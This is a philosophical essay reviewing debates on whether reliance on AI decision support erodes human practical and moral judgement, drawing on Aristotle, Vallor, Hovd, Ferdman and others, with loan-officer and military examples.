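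People have a reason to care about losing their capacity for judgement, whatever they think happiness is, because somebody has to decide what a system should aim at, notice when it is wrong and take over when it fails. But this reason gets weaker as the systems improve, and it covers only the skills people need to supervise them.

The value of exercising judgement is harder to defend without the function argument. Eisikovits and Feldman fall back on the idea that the ability to judge is a large part of what people value about themselves, so people care about more than outcomes. This is plausible, but people differ. A loan officer who cares more about gardening than her job may lose nothing she values when the bank automates her decisions, whereas the function argument implies that she is worse off whether she minds or not. Without that argument, judging is one good among many, which a society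 might reasonably trade for fairer loans. Eisikovits and Feldman seem to accept this when they ask, at a minimum, for a serious public discussion of whether the trade is worth making.

### Whether fewer occasions mean less capacity

The number of cases a person judges is a poor measure of how much practice she gets. Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 applications a year and software takes over the 900 easy ones. If she spends the saved time on the 100 hard ones and finds out how those loans turn out, she may well become a better judge. If the bank instead gives her thousands of the software's decisions to approve, she will probably get worse. A trainee needs the easy applications too, because they teach her what a normal one looks like. The claim that automation removes necessary practice is therefore stronger for people who are still learning than for those who already judge well.

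The quality of the old practice also matters. Aristotle observed that people become bad lyre players, as well as good ones, by playing the lyre. A manager who has hired on instinct for twenty years, and never learned what became of the people he rejected, has had plenty of practice but may have mostly reinforced his own prejudices.

The federal judges provide a rough test of what happens when people regain occasions to use their judgement. After about eighteen years of binding sentencing guidelines, the courts began departing from them again in large numbers. This suggests that judges were still willing to use their discretion, but not that they used it well. They had also continued their other work throughout that period, including trials, and some had learned to sentence before the guidelines existed.

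New technology also creates new occasions for judgement. A doctor has to decide when to trust a prediction, and a manager has to decide whether to let software write to an employee who is about to lose his job. Eisikovits and Feldman consider one such group, the choices people make with apps that track their sleep, food and heart rate. They object that these choices concern only the person making them, while practical judgement develops by attending to other people. They also fear that so much data about one's own life encourages self-importance.

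Their reply seems too strong. Aristotle describes the practically wise person as deliberating well about what is good for himself as part of living well overall, and he counts moderation in food and drink as a virtue. A diabetic who uses a glucose monitor to plan her meals is surely exercising some judgement. A fairer complaint is that many of these apps also give instructions, such as when to wake up.

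Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, doubts a different assumption, that people will hand over their decisions often enough to damage their judgement. He discusses hypothetical artificial moral agents, which would choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations. He argues that these agents could not bear responsibility, because responsibility requires moral perception, which depends partly on feelings such as fear, pity and shame. Since people could not pass responsibility to such a machine, he thinks they would have a reason to stay involved in deliberation.

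Responsibility can also make people more likely to defer. A doctor who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong has more to explain than one who followed it, so deferring may feel safer because she will have to answer for the result. Often the individual doesn't get to choose. Forer never decided to defer to the statute, and a loan officer has no say once her bank has bought software that rejects applications automatically.

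### From work into private life

Eisikovits and Feldman cautiously suggest that someone who uses less judgement at work may well become a worse judge at home too. The claim is important to their case because otherwise a person who lost her judgement about loans might still be a wise mother and friend.

Spillover occurs only if practice in one part of life affects judgement in another. Aristotle gives this some support, since he treats phronesis as concerned with living well in general rather than with health or strength in particular. But many skills are narrower: a superb chess player can be hopeless with money. Perhaps listening to a stranger explain a missed payment makes someone a better listener at home, but knowing which trades are seasonal probably doesn't.

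If practice transfers easily, however, it should transfer in both directions. Someone who raises children, cares for a parent and helps run a tenants' association would bring that practice to the bank, which would partly make up for the practice the bank's software takes away. If practice hardly transfers, automation at work should have little effect on her judgement in private life. The spillover is therefore serious only if work supplies a kind of practice that private life doesn't. It might, because work takes up many hours and brings people into contact with strangers they didn't choose and can't simply avoid.

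To test the claim, researchers could follow two similar groups of employees, one of which loses its discretionary decisions to software while the other keeps them. They would need to do the following:

- Measure both groups' unaided judgement about private matters before the change and perhaps two years afterwards. They could use realistic dilemmas, along with ratings from friends and relatives.
- Record what the employees did with any time they saved.
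- Separate the effect of judging less from the effects of lower pay, boredom or fear of redundancy, any of which could make someone worse company at home.

Random assignment would be best, for example if a bank introduced the software at randomly chosen branches a few years before the others. If doctors read scans less accurately after using an AI tool, that would support the claim about lost capacity at work, but it wouldn't show that they had become worse at advising their children.

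### Higher judgements, or more leisure

Optimists reply that automation frees people for better work. Once software handles the routine loans, the officer can help design lending policy. Eisikovits and Feldman accept that this will happen to some people, but they don't think everyone can become a strategist. Companies buy the technology largely to provide the same products and services with fewer staff, so most of the people it frees will not move into better jobs. Eisikovits and Feldman cite estimates that a third or more of existing jobs will disappear within a generation.

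Their argument does not depend on that forecast. An HR manager could keep her job and her pay but have fewer chances to exercise judgement because she now confirms the software's shortlist. Another company could keep all its staff and give them more time for each difficult case. The argument depends on who gets to make the remaining decisions, and junior employees seem the least likely to.

Other optimists say that people could practise judgement in family life, hobbies and the arts. Eisikovits and Feldman answer that this depends on two kinds of luck. Governments would have to make secure leisure widely available, and people would have to use it actively instead of slipping into what the philosopher John Danaher calls moral patiency, in which people mostly have things done for them. Eisikovits and Feldman see no reason to prefer hypothetical future goods to skills that people have now.

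This is a good reply to anyone who treats the leisure as guaranteed, but it makes the loss sound more certain than it is. Eisikovits and Feldman call the losses of skill "concrete and ongoing" without measuring them, so they are comparing one prediction with another. They may also overrate paid work as a way to develop judgement. Many people who have never held a management job, including full-time parents and carers, make hard decisions about other people every day. Aristotle himself says in the *Politics* that citizens need leisure to develop virtue.

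### What people owe to those they judge

Eisikovits and Feldman call one objection to their own argument powerful. It concerns the people affected by the decisions. If software would treat the roofer more fairly than a loan officer would, he could reasonably ask why he should be refused a loan for a van so that she can develop her character. The virtuous choice might be for her to recognise the limits of her judgement and let the software decide.

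They reply that people value exercising judgement as well as getting good outcomes, and that a loss of judgement at work could spread beyond it. Neither reply gives the roofer much reason to accept the officer's mistakes, since he suffers the consequences while she gets most of the benefit of her practice.

Hospitals let trainees practise on patients, which seems acceptable because future patients will need experienced doctors and because a senior doctor is supervising. The same reasoning would justify some practice for loan officers if banks will continue to need people who can judge an application, but not practice meant only for the officers' own flourishing.

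The strength of the objection depends on the alternative to automation. In the invented scores for the three loan officers, an officer who judged unaided made twelve fewer sound decisions per hundred than automatic decline did, but an officer who wrote down her own view before seeing the system's information made only one fewer. If real systems behaved like that, officers could keep exercising their judgement with very little loss to applicants.

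### Fulfilment, deference and heeding

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, philosophers based in Taiwan, looked for a compromise of this kind in 2024. They think Eisikovits and Feldman's replies mostly restate the value of judging without answering the case for better outcomes. To make the conflict as sharp as possible, they imagine a perfect superintelligence that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking and poses no danger to them. They then set out three "epistemic" principles, so called because they concern knowledge and belief.

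| Principle | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic fulfilment | Exercising reason, the distinctive human function, is necessary for flourishing. People should pursue and prioritise whatever is necessary for flourishing. | People should exercise their rational capacity as much as possible. |
| Epistemic deference | A superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true. If that holds on most topics, we should defer to its opinion. | We should defer to the superintelligence. |
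| Epistemic heed | People strive to fulfil their nature by reasoning but can make mistakes, and a perfect superintelligence can guarantee against them. If it can, people should heed its opinion whenever possible. | People should exercise their rational capacity as much as possible while heeding the superintelligence. |

Tsai and Ku find the fulfilment principle implicit in Eisikovits and Feldman's argument. The argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises allow. Like practice, food is necessary for flourishing, but nobody should eat as much as possible. If people need only enough practice to become and remain good judges, they can defer to AI on many questions without harm.

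The deference principle comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In discussing how to choose a superintelligence's values, Bostrom proposed leaving some of that thinking to the superintelligence, because people may be badly confused about what they want or what is right. He also warned that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human values. His principle is about whose beliefs are more likely to be true, so it gives no reason to trust a system that knows a great deal but does not share those values. Tsai and Ku avoid this problem by assuming that their system is perfect.

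To heed the superintelligence, in their account, a person does roughly this:

1. She forms a judgement of her own.
2. She works out what the system's opinion means, and what reasoning and data led to it.
3. She compares the two and notes where they differ.
4. Where they differ, she considers why the system might be right. It may have processed more data, calculated probabilities better or avoided a human bias.
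5. She decides in the light of both, leaning towards the system when it is evidently superior.

Tsai and Ku offer this as a suggestion and think of heeding as a skill. They add that a person can learn from disagreements by going back to find where her own reasoning went wrong.

Working out the system's reasons may be the hardest part. A superintelligence might reach its conclusion in a way no human could follow, and many current models produce no usable explanation. The person could then compare her reasoning only with the system's conclusion, and could learn that she was probably wrong without learning why.

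### Zagzebski on replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who studies authority over belief, gives a more precise version of the case for deferring completely, adapting an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. She holds that when an authority believes something, this fact *replaces* a person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same kind of reason to believe the opposite.

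A patient might think she probably has a tension headache. If her neurologist says it is migraine, and the neurologist really is an authority for her, Zagzebski thinks the patient should stop counting her own hunch. The hunch shouldn't make her, say, 20% less confident in the diagnosis.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains that extending this view to AI is appealing because if an authority reliably does better than you, mixing your own reasons with its answer risks making you less accurate. But Lange rejects the extension. An AI system may lack facts that the user has, yet its track record can lead her to assume that it has considered them. Systems that shape what people read can also make it hard for them to notice that their trust is misplaced. And someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with none.

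Lange proposes that users treat the output as one contributory reason among others. In his practical version, a user withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

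Otherwise she defers. This is closer to Zagzebski's view than it first appears, because in an ordinary case the system's answer still settles the matter. A hospital could check the first three conditions without anyone looking closely at the patient. Only the last requires the doctor to examine the child and form some view of what matters, and only that condition would help with the two patients whose measurements matched.

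### When the system is nearly always right

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes the right lending decision 95% of the time and an officer does so 75% of the time. Each decision is either to approve or to decline, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 400 applications, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Officer right** | 285 | 15 |
| **Officer wrong** | 95 | 5 |

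The officer and the system disagree about 110 applications, and the system is right about 95 of these. The officer would make 300 correct decisions if she always followed her own view and 380 if she always deferred to the system.

Her own view still helps the bank find the system's mistakes. When she and the system agree, they are right in 285 cases out of 290, or about 98%. When they disagree, the system is right only about 86% of the time, and these cases include fifteen of its twenty mistakes. If she re-examines them and corrects ten mistakes but wrongly overturns five good decisions, the number of correct decisions rises from 380 to 385. If she corrects ten but wrongly overturns twenty, it falls to 370. Heeding produces better decisions than deference only if she is right in more than half of her overrides.

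This gets harder as the system improves. At 99.9% accuracy, the officer would be right in only about three of every thousand disagreements, and she would need to be very good at recognising those three. With Tsai and Ku's perfect superintelligence, every disagreement would be her mistake. A rational person who wanted the right answer would then always adopt the system's answer, whether she heeded the system or deferred to it.

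The calculation may overstate or understate the value of her judgement. If she and the system read the same file, they will probably make some of the same mistakes, so her agreement will be less reassuring. But if she can see something the system can't, such as how a child has changed since the morning, her disagreements will be much more informative than the average suggests.

So heeding is fairly stable when a person has information of her own. When she doesn't, it is an unstable way of getting right answers, but it can still be a good way to learn. A student who attempts each exercise before turning to the answers at the back of the book learns more than one who copies them, although both end up with the same answers. But an officer who has learned that she is nearly always wrong when she disagrees has little reason to form a view at all, particularly at the end of the week. Unless she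 cares about learning, or her employer requires her to record a view first, heeding will probably turn into deference.

Tsai and Ku consider the objection that heeding wastes effort when the system is right anyway. They reply that people walk, jog and run to places they could reach faster by other means because they want the exercise. The comparison works well for someone using her own time, but a doctor who took longer to reach a diagnosis for the practice would be delaying treatment for a child who was getting worse.

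### One's own life and other people's

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge, distinguishes firsthand knowledge, which people reach by their own reasoning, from secondhand knowledge, which they get by trusting someone else. He accepts that secondhand knowledge is real knowledge, even about values. He thinks it is all people need for many financial, legal and medical questions, because the answer is useful whether or not they understand it. But he thinks deeper choices call for rational guidance that deference can't provide.

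*AI as IA* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A man who leaves most of his investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, doesn't deserve criticism. Someone who systematically deferred to a moral adviser on serious choices, and could justify them only by repeating what it had told her, would arguably have failed to develop an important part of herself.

When a choice concerns a person's own life, she can decide how much accuracy to give up to make it herself. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job to look after her father. She can rely completely on a system to work out what she would live on. If it also predicts that she will regret leaving, she might consider that carefully and leave anyway. Even if the system predicts regret more accurately than she does, she has a good reason to make the decision herself, because she will have to live with it and explain it to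 herself later. Her choice will also affect other people, so her freedom to get it wrong has limits.

A loan officer or a judge has no such freedom to be less accurate when the decision affects someone else. Her own development is a poor reason for giving the roofer or the defendant a worse decision. She may still have good reasons to weigh a system's advice instead of deferring to it, because doing so can benefit other people. She might catch the system's mistakes, keep a skill that the public will need if the system fails, or be able to explain the decision to the person it affects.

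She could also practise without putting anyone at risk. A bank might ask her to judge closed applications, or to record her own decision on each new one while the system's answer takes effect. This would probably preserve much of her ability to judge. An Aristotelian could object that a decision with no consequences isn't fully a decision, and that she would never learn what it is like to refuse someone and be responsible for it. That objection seems right about some of what judges do, but it is much less convincing when the decision is whether a roofer can afford a van.

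Some decisions about other people don't fit the official's position, because the other person wants more than a correct answer. A daughter who asks her father whether he forgives her wants him to have thought about it. If he asked a system and passed on its verdict, she could fairly complain, even if he would have reached the same verdict himself.

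## Moral deskilling and the role of institutions

Eisikovits and Feldman worry that people in general will lose practice in judging. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology then at Santa Clara University, had already made a similar argument about particular occupations, starting with soldiers. She used the term moral deskilling for the loss of skill in moral judgement that occurs when people no longer have occasions to practise it. Sigurd Hovd of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argues instead that new technology harms moral judgement mostly by changing what an institution can do, even if everyone who works there is as good a person as before. If he is right, giving staff more practice will solve only part of the problem.

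### From machinists to soldiers

The word "deskilling" comes from debates about Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist study of work. Braverman described how managers split skilled crafts into small, simple tasks and transferred the craftsmen's knowledge to machines and procedures. Industry as a whole came to use more knowledge, but managers and engineers held most of it, and each worker became easier to replace. Hovd (2023) stresses in *Tools of war and virtue* that Braverman was mainly concerned with workers losing control over production, rather than with society losing ability.

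Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, gives a second reason to regret deskilling, which is that some skills are valuable in themselves. Even if machines made perfect furniture, many people would be sorry if nobody could build a chair any more. She thinks moral skills have far more of this kind of value than craft skills do.

Vallor uses "moral skill" to mean practical knowledge of how to act well. It falls short of virtue, because a person can have the knowledge and fail to use it, or use it for bad reasons. A manager may know how to tell someone kindly that he has lost his job, but do so only when her own boss is present. Without the skill, however, even someone who sincerely wants to do right will often get it wrong. Hovd doubts that Aristotle treats moral skill as something separate that underlies virtue, but he thinks Vallor's argument works equally well either way, since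 skill and virtue both form through habituation.

In Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, as Hovd reports it, moral skill needs several things in order to form:

- people who already have the skill, for the learner to watch;
- some basic motivation to acquire it;
- cognitive and emotional resources;
- surroundings that offer enough chances to practise.

Automated weapons mainly threaten people's chances to practise moral judgement. Armed forces often promise to keep a human "on the loop" to supervise the system and veto its decisions if necessary. Vallor doubts that this would teach the supervisor much. By 2013 some systems already allowed only a fraction of a second for a veto, and planners expected one person to oversee dozens or hundreds of machines. The machines would also be poor models to learn from, because they react and reason very differently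 from people.

In one of Vallor's examples, which involves no weapons, an algorithm detects an intrusion into a government network and prompts a human supervisor to approve a counter-attack. To overrule it sensibly, the supervisor needs to have made similar decisions, got some wrong, and been corrected by people who know better. The first supervisors may have that experience from earlier jobs. Their successors will only ever have approved or rejected the algorithm's proposals, and Vallor asks what wisdom they could contribute.

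She also applies the idea to new media and to social robots. Someone who constantly switches between screens may become worse at the sustained attention needed to notice that a friend is upset. A robot that looks after an elderly man could take away the daily tasks through which his son learns to care for him. These examples are less convincing than the military one, because the technology leaves people much freer to keep practising. A son who no longer has to lift his father may have more energy to sit and talk to him.

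### Upskilling, and why markets may not provide it

Vallor does not think deskilling is inevitable. She notes that scholars lost interest in the concept partly because computers seemed to improve as many jobs as they degraded, freeing people from filing and copying to do more demanding work. AI could likewise improve moral skill. It might point out morally important features of a battlefield that a soldier would otherwise miss, or show him how well his pattern of decisions fits the standards of restraint he is supposed to meet. She suggests restricting automated warfare to situations where human judgement consistently fails with intolerable results, and leaving soldiers plenty of other decisions to make.

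But Vallor thinks that market and cultural forces do not currently favour these better uses. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she adds that automation eventually created new fields for human expertise in the past, but that economic and political conditions may break this pattern. She argues that employers will find machine expertise, or something that looks like it, an increasingly convenient substitute.

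Employers may not notice deskilling, because performance with the system can stay steady while unaided skill declines. An employer who measures only the final decisions will see little reason to pay for staff to practise making them without the system.

### Hovd's objections and Hugh Thompson

Hovd's main objection is that Vallor has to treat military virtue as largely separate from civilian virtue. Vallor says that soldiers can acquire courage and discipline only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. If military courage is just ordinary courage in a particular setting, a decent person who has never fought already knows a good deal about right and wrong in war. She may need technical training and a clear picture of what is happening, but not a new character.

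A story that Hovd takes from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre seems to support him. In 2004, Scharre was in a sniper team on the Afghan border when villagers spotted them. A girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. She was technically a lawful target under the laws of war, but none of the soldiers suggested shooting her. They presumably didn't need experience of combat to know it would be wrong.

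Hovd draws two awkward consequences from Vallor's view. First, most soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so any virtue they have must build on what they learned earlier. Second, if only people with experience of war can judge how soldiers behave, civilian control of the armed forces is hard to justify, because the US Congress would be as badly placed to judge them as Vallor's inexperienced supervisor.

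The point about combat is strong. The point about Congress is weaker, because legislators mostly judge policies, have time to do it and can call experienced officers as witnesses. If no officer had ever made the relevant decisions, Congress would lose its best witnesses too. Vallor's 2013 argument also requires only that a supervisor have practised the same or similar kinds of decisions, so it doesn't depend on military virtue being wholly separate.

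Hovd and Vallor both admire Hugh Thompson. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. Thompson, a warrant officer, was supporting the operation in an observation helicopter. When he realised what was happening, he tried to stop it, and landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers.

Vallor uses Thompson as an example of the moral skill that people can exercise even in war. Hovd asks where Thompson got that skill. According to Trent Angers's biography, Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity, and denounced the racism around them in Georgia. He had been a boy scout and was active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks a man with that background might well have been fit to supervise autonomous weapons.

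Thompson's childhood can't fully explain what he did, though. Many of the soldiers on the ground had presumably been to church and scout meetings too, and biographers of heroes tend to look for early signs of heroism. Thompson also had a view of the village, enough time to understand what he saw, and a helicopter he could use to block the soldiers. Someone with the same character who was supervising a hundred drones, with half a second to veto each strike, might never have learned that a massacre was happening. Vallor's worry about such supervisors therefore still holds despite Hovd's objection, but part of the problem is the design of the job, not the supervisor's lack of practice.

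### Virtue that depends on an institution

This fits Hovd's own theory, which starts from the idea that skills depend on their surroundings. A decent trumpeter may play worse in the thin air of a high mountain. In 1951 and 1964 the American professional basketball league widened the lane, the marked area in front of the basket. This reduced the advantage of very tall players such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain, although their height and ability had not changed.

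Hovd thinks professional virtues depend on institutions in a similar way. By an institution he means an organisation of distinct roles, held together by a shared purpose, formal rules and informal customs. A soldier's practical wisdom aims at the safety of a whole political community, which nobody can secure alone, so he can exercise it only as part of a larger effort. Hovd takes this from Thomas Aquinas, who held that commanders and subordinates need different kinds of prudence. On this account, a subordinate who obeys well also considers whether an order serves the common good.

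He then uses the theory of extended cognition. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking, rather than just an aid to it, and that other people might play the same role. Shaun Gallagher and Anthony Crisafi later extended this to institutions such as the law, which help people reach conclusions that they could not reach in their own heads. A loan officer's judgement might depend on a colleague who understands seasonal trades and a manager who will listen to a case for an exception. If the bank moved both of them to another city, she would immediately become worse at judging some applications.

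Machura (2024), in *Framing the Virtue-Ethical Account in the Ethics of Technology*, defends a related idea, the extended virtue model, in which a person and a device can have a virtue together. In his example, someone's watch prompts him to cut short a chat with a friend, so that he shows respect for another person by meeting her on time. The model contrasts with a "phronetic" model, in which only human beings have moral agency and they should keep a reflective distance from their technology, and with Vallor's model of new virtues for a technological age.

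The watch is a favourable case for Machura's argument, which relies on people choosing devices to shape their own conduct. But a loan officer rarely chooses her scoring software. A virtue that exists only in combination with a device also disappears when the device does, and calling the virtue "extended" doesn't establish whether that dependence is acceptable. It probably is for a watch, which is reliable and easy to check, but a software company can change a scoring model without the officer noticing.

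### When a change of scale changes the decision

Hovd's main example of institutional deskilling is scale. An army that wants to do more killing with autonomous weapons can buy more of them without finding more people to operate them. Drones have already had a milder version of this effect. They still need pilots, but the pilots require less training and face no immediate danger, so air strikes cost less money and need less political support.

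Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, defended drone strikes on Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders by arguing that nothing about the technology itself violated the laws of war. The United States had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd replies that considering the technology "itself" ignores the scale of its use. Each strike might pass a legal test on its own while civilians live for years in fear of the aircraft overhead. Drone operators and officials who review strikes one at a time are unlikely to see this. Hovd therefore thinks ethical deskilling is more likely among military leaders than among ordinary operators.

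Something similar could happen in lending. An officer who misunderstands roofers' winter incomes will turn down a few good applicants a year, who can try another bank. If most banks buy the same scoring model and it makes the same mistake, roofers all over the country may be unable to borrow. Each rejection looks defensible, and it may be nobody's job at any of the banks to review them together.

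It is debatable whether this counts as deskilling, since nobody has to lose an ability. The officers could score exactly as before on a test of old applications (H1 = H0). The test would not detect the problem because the problem is new. "Mismatch" might be a better word, but Hovd is right that testing individuals one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

Hovd is less convincing when he says that moving ethical knowledge from professionals' heads into technology and procedures is largely unproblematic for the institution. Sometimes the move is plainly an improvement, as when a hospital's software blocks a lethal dose instead of relying on a tired doctor to remember the limit. But somebody still has to notice when the software no longer fits the patients. Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* describes Aalto University research on an accounting firm where reliance on automation made employees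 complacent and less able to assess the results. Unless someone else can assess them, the firm has lost that ability too.

### How organisations suppress judgement

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, examine how an organisation might lose its judgement without deciding to. They contrast judgement with "reckoning", Brian Cantwell Smith's term for the kind of calculation computers do. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they hold that people who judge use imagination and empathy to work out which values are at stake while they examine a situation. Reckoning can be part of judgement but does not itself involve any. It starts from data treated as facts and from goals that somebody has fixed in advance.

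The replacement happens gradually. To automate a decision, an organisation has to express the relevant facts and values in a form that a computer can process, and it leaves out whatever it can't express this way. Moser and colleagues call this "ontological assimilation". People then get used to the resulting decisions. Since a society's morality develops partly through how people settle conflicts, their idea of what *ought* to happen may change as well. For example, people who wear fitness trackers may come to think of health as a set of numbers. Some children who spoke to digital assistants picked up a commanding tone that their parents found rude.

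Moser and colleagues describe three possible situations:

- Algorithms lead, and morality eventually becomes algorithmic.
- People stay in control and use algorithms merely as tools.
- Algorithms and people already shape decisions together, so that algorithms influence the judgement that is supposed to control them.

They think organisations are in the third situation but mistake it for the second, and that this illusion of control could lead organisations into the first. They don't expect codes of conduct to prevent this, citing evidence that such codes do little to control how people behave.

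Their most serious example is a Dutch programme against fraud in child benefits, whose unjust results led the government to resign in 2021. They attribute the injustice to reliance on reckoning. That may well be part of the cause, but officials had to act on the algorithm's results to recover money from families, and the families needed someone with the authority to listen to them and reverse a decision.

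The other examples are mostly anecdotes and don't show how often organisations lose judgement in this way. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether computers can only reckon. If a bank's form has no space for the roofer's explanation, the explanation is lost whether the form goes to a neural network or to a clerk with a rule book. Vallor similarly concedes that legalistic templates and decision trees could deskill soldiers without any new technology.

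Moser and colleagues recommend using AI only for reckoning, refusing to let it substitute for judgement, and teaching judgement throughout the business school curriculum. Teaching seems a weak remedy for the problem they describe, because a graduate with excellent judgement may still work at a bank that gives her four minutes to review each file.

### Ferdman on deskilling as a structural problem

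Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, objects to any remedy that relies mainly on individual effort. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), she says it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" (Carl Mitcham's phrase) who resist deskilling through willpower alone.

Ferdman distinguishes ordinary skills from basic human capacities. Societies can often lose a skill such as basket-weaving without much harm, because people develop others. Losing the capacities to know, to create, to form relationships or to persist with something difficult would make people's lives worse. These capacities develop slowly, usually with the help of mentors, who pass on both how to do something and why it is worth doing well. She thinks mentoring works much better in person.

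That account adds to Vallor's list of conditions because it holds that people come to value a capacity by developing it. Someone who has developed it only slightly may therefore not recognise its value. If many people are in that position, the next generation will have fewer mentors and less motivation to develop the capacity. The decline could then reinforce itself, even if each person were free to practise.

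Ferdman explains the influence of technology through "affordances", the actions that an environment makes possible and invites. A library, for example, invites people to read. She calls an environment capacity-hostile if it offers few opportunities to use a capacity and discourages people from looking for more. Her earlier paper, *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* (2024), argued that technology can degrade human capacities in the long run in this way.

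Ferdman's main case is the language model as personal assistant. She does not object to using one as a calendar or to talk over a goal. But people who ask it how to spend a free hour, how to settle a quarrel and which career to choose may end up following plans instead of making them. They also miss the chance to deepen a friendship by giving and taking advice. Users could tell the assistant to make them less dependent on it, but Ferdman thinks only a superhero would. She wants developers to build assistants that teach people to plan and then encourage them to stop using the tool, and she wants societies to provide places where people meet, such as libraries and community centres. In the summary of a talk, she also supports regulation against capacity-hostile AI environments.

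Regulators would find Ferdman's distinction hard to apply. Whether an assistant is hostile to its users' capacities depends partly on what they do with the time it saves, which nobody can tell from its design. A nurse who lets it plan her week, for example, may spend the extra hour helping her daughter through a difficult friendship, which also takes practical judgement. Ferdman's theory also assumes, much as Aristotle's function argument does, that people flourish by developing their capacities. A loan officer who would rather spend her time gardening may disagree.

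### Predictions and remedies

| | Where the loss occurs | What to expect | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vallor | In people who no longer practise | Supervisors become less fit to overrule the system with each generation | Keep real decisions for people, and build tools that improve their skill |
| Hovd | In the fit between people and an institution that can now do more | Leaders miss the moral effects of scale, even if their staff are as capable as ever | Give decision-makers the knowledge and incentives to notice and respond |
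| Moser and colleagues | In decisions that an organisation recasts as calculation | People believe they are in control while their standards change | Restrict AI to calculation, and teach judgement |
| Ferdman | In surroundings that no longer invite people to use their capacities | Most people fail to make up for what they lose, and come to value it less | Change the design of tools, public places and regulation |

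A bank could find out how much an officer's judgement depends on her own skill and how much on her working conditions. Suppose she moves from a branch where she can investigate applications to one where she has four minutes for each, and returns two years later. Her decisions will probably get worse on her first day at the new branch, because she has less time. When she returns, any immediate recovery shows how much of the decline was due to the branch's conditions, and any recovery that takes months of practice shows how much skill she had lost. Remedies should address conditions and skill in proportion to their share of the decline, which may differ a great deal between a bank and an army.

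If judgement sits in persons, the remedy is practice, with experienced people to learn from and news of how decisions turned out. If it sits partly in institutions, they also need:

- **Roles:** someone whose job is to look at the pattern of decisions as well as at single cases.
- **Discretion:** authority to depart from the system's recommendation.
- **Appeal:** a way for the roofer to reach a person who can change the result.
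- **Staffing:** enough people to use that authority, which also depends on detailed rules about overrides and workload.

Neither remedy is enough without the other. Judge Forer had years of practice, but the law gave her no discretion over Michael's sentence. A recruit given complete discretion might not know how to use it if they had never judged an application.

A bank could combine them in an appeals team, where disputed rejections might go to an experienced officer working with a trainee. The roofer would get a hearing, and the officer would stay in practice. The trainee would get difficult cases and someone to learn from, and would eventually find out whether the borrowers repaid. If the team noticed that it kept reversing rejections of people in seasonal trades, a pattern no single file could show, it could tell the managers who control the scoring model.

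Appeals alone would give the team a distorted picture, because many rejected applicants give up, and people who get loans they can't afford rarely complain until later. The team should therefore also judge a random sample of ordinary applications. An army could do something similar by rotating the supervisors of automated systems through posts where people still make the decisions, if it keeps such posts.

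Practice and institutional performance can also conflict. A procedure that captures what the best officers know may improve decisions now but leave new recruits with less to work out for themselves. A bank that keeps an appeals team pays for it every year, while a competitor can save the money and hire the officers it has trained when it needs them. Vallor's doubts about markets apply here too, so a regulator or a professional body might have to require every bank to keep an appeals team.

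## The case that decision support can strengthen judgement

Vallor thought AI could improve people's moral skill as well as erode it, though she expected markets to favour the erosion. Other philosophers are more hopeful. They make three arguments, and each could succeed even if the others fail:

- Decision support can save people's judgement for the decisions that most need it.
- Software can ask questions instead of giving answers, and so train the person who uses it.
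- Pessimists assume that users will defer to these systems, and many users may not.

### Saving judgement for the hardest decisions

A doctor usually makes worse decisions at the end of a night shift than at the start. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build a theory on facts like this. They treat judgement as a resource that people have in limited supply over any given period, use in each decision and recover through rest. Fatigue, emotional stress and too many demands at once deplete it, and people then overlook information and make dangerous choices. Experienced people use less of it on each decision than novices do, because they quickly see what the decision calls for.

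The theory is meant to help people decide when to use opaque AI systems, whose workings neither users nor developers can follow. Because such systems can be unpredictable, Wood and Rebera think they should be off by default. A person should consider using one only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for her current and upcoming tasks. Even then, she should first look for more transparent software or a colleague who can help.

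Their main example is a military commander facing an enemy that is mobilising aircraft, drones and ground forces but has not yet attacked. She can cope with this, but she thinks a second front or sabotage behind her lines would overwhelm her. Everyone above and below her is equally stretched. If she carries on alone and the attack widens, nobody may notice her first small lapses, but together they could lead to deaths. She could instead let software analyse some of the surveillance reports, or launch interceptors under conditions she has set in advance. She could even let it choose and fire on incoming missiles and drones, but no other targets. Each option would save a different amount of judgement, and choosing between them would use some up.

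On this account, delegating is itself an exercise of judgement, because the commander has to know her own limits and the system's. Wood compares a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns to read small signs of what the animal is about to do.

Yang gives the civilian example of a hospital ethics committee deciding who should receive donated organs. Software compiles the medical data, flags inconsistent records, estimates chances of survival and finds similar past cases. The committee can then spend its time on harder questions, such as how to weigh the length of a patient's life against its quality. Most of this work is routine for the software to take over, but finding similar cases is not, because somebody has to decide which similarities matter. For Aristotle, recognising what kind of case one is facing is a large part of practical wisdom.

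### Whether judgement is really a resource

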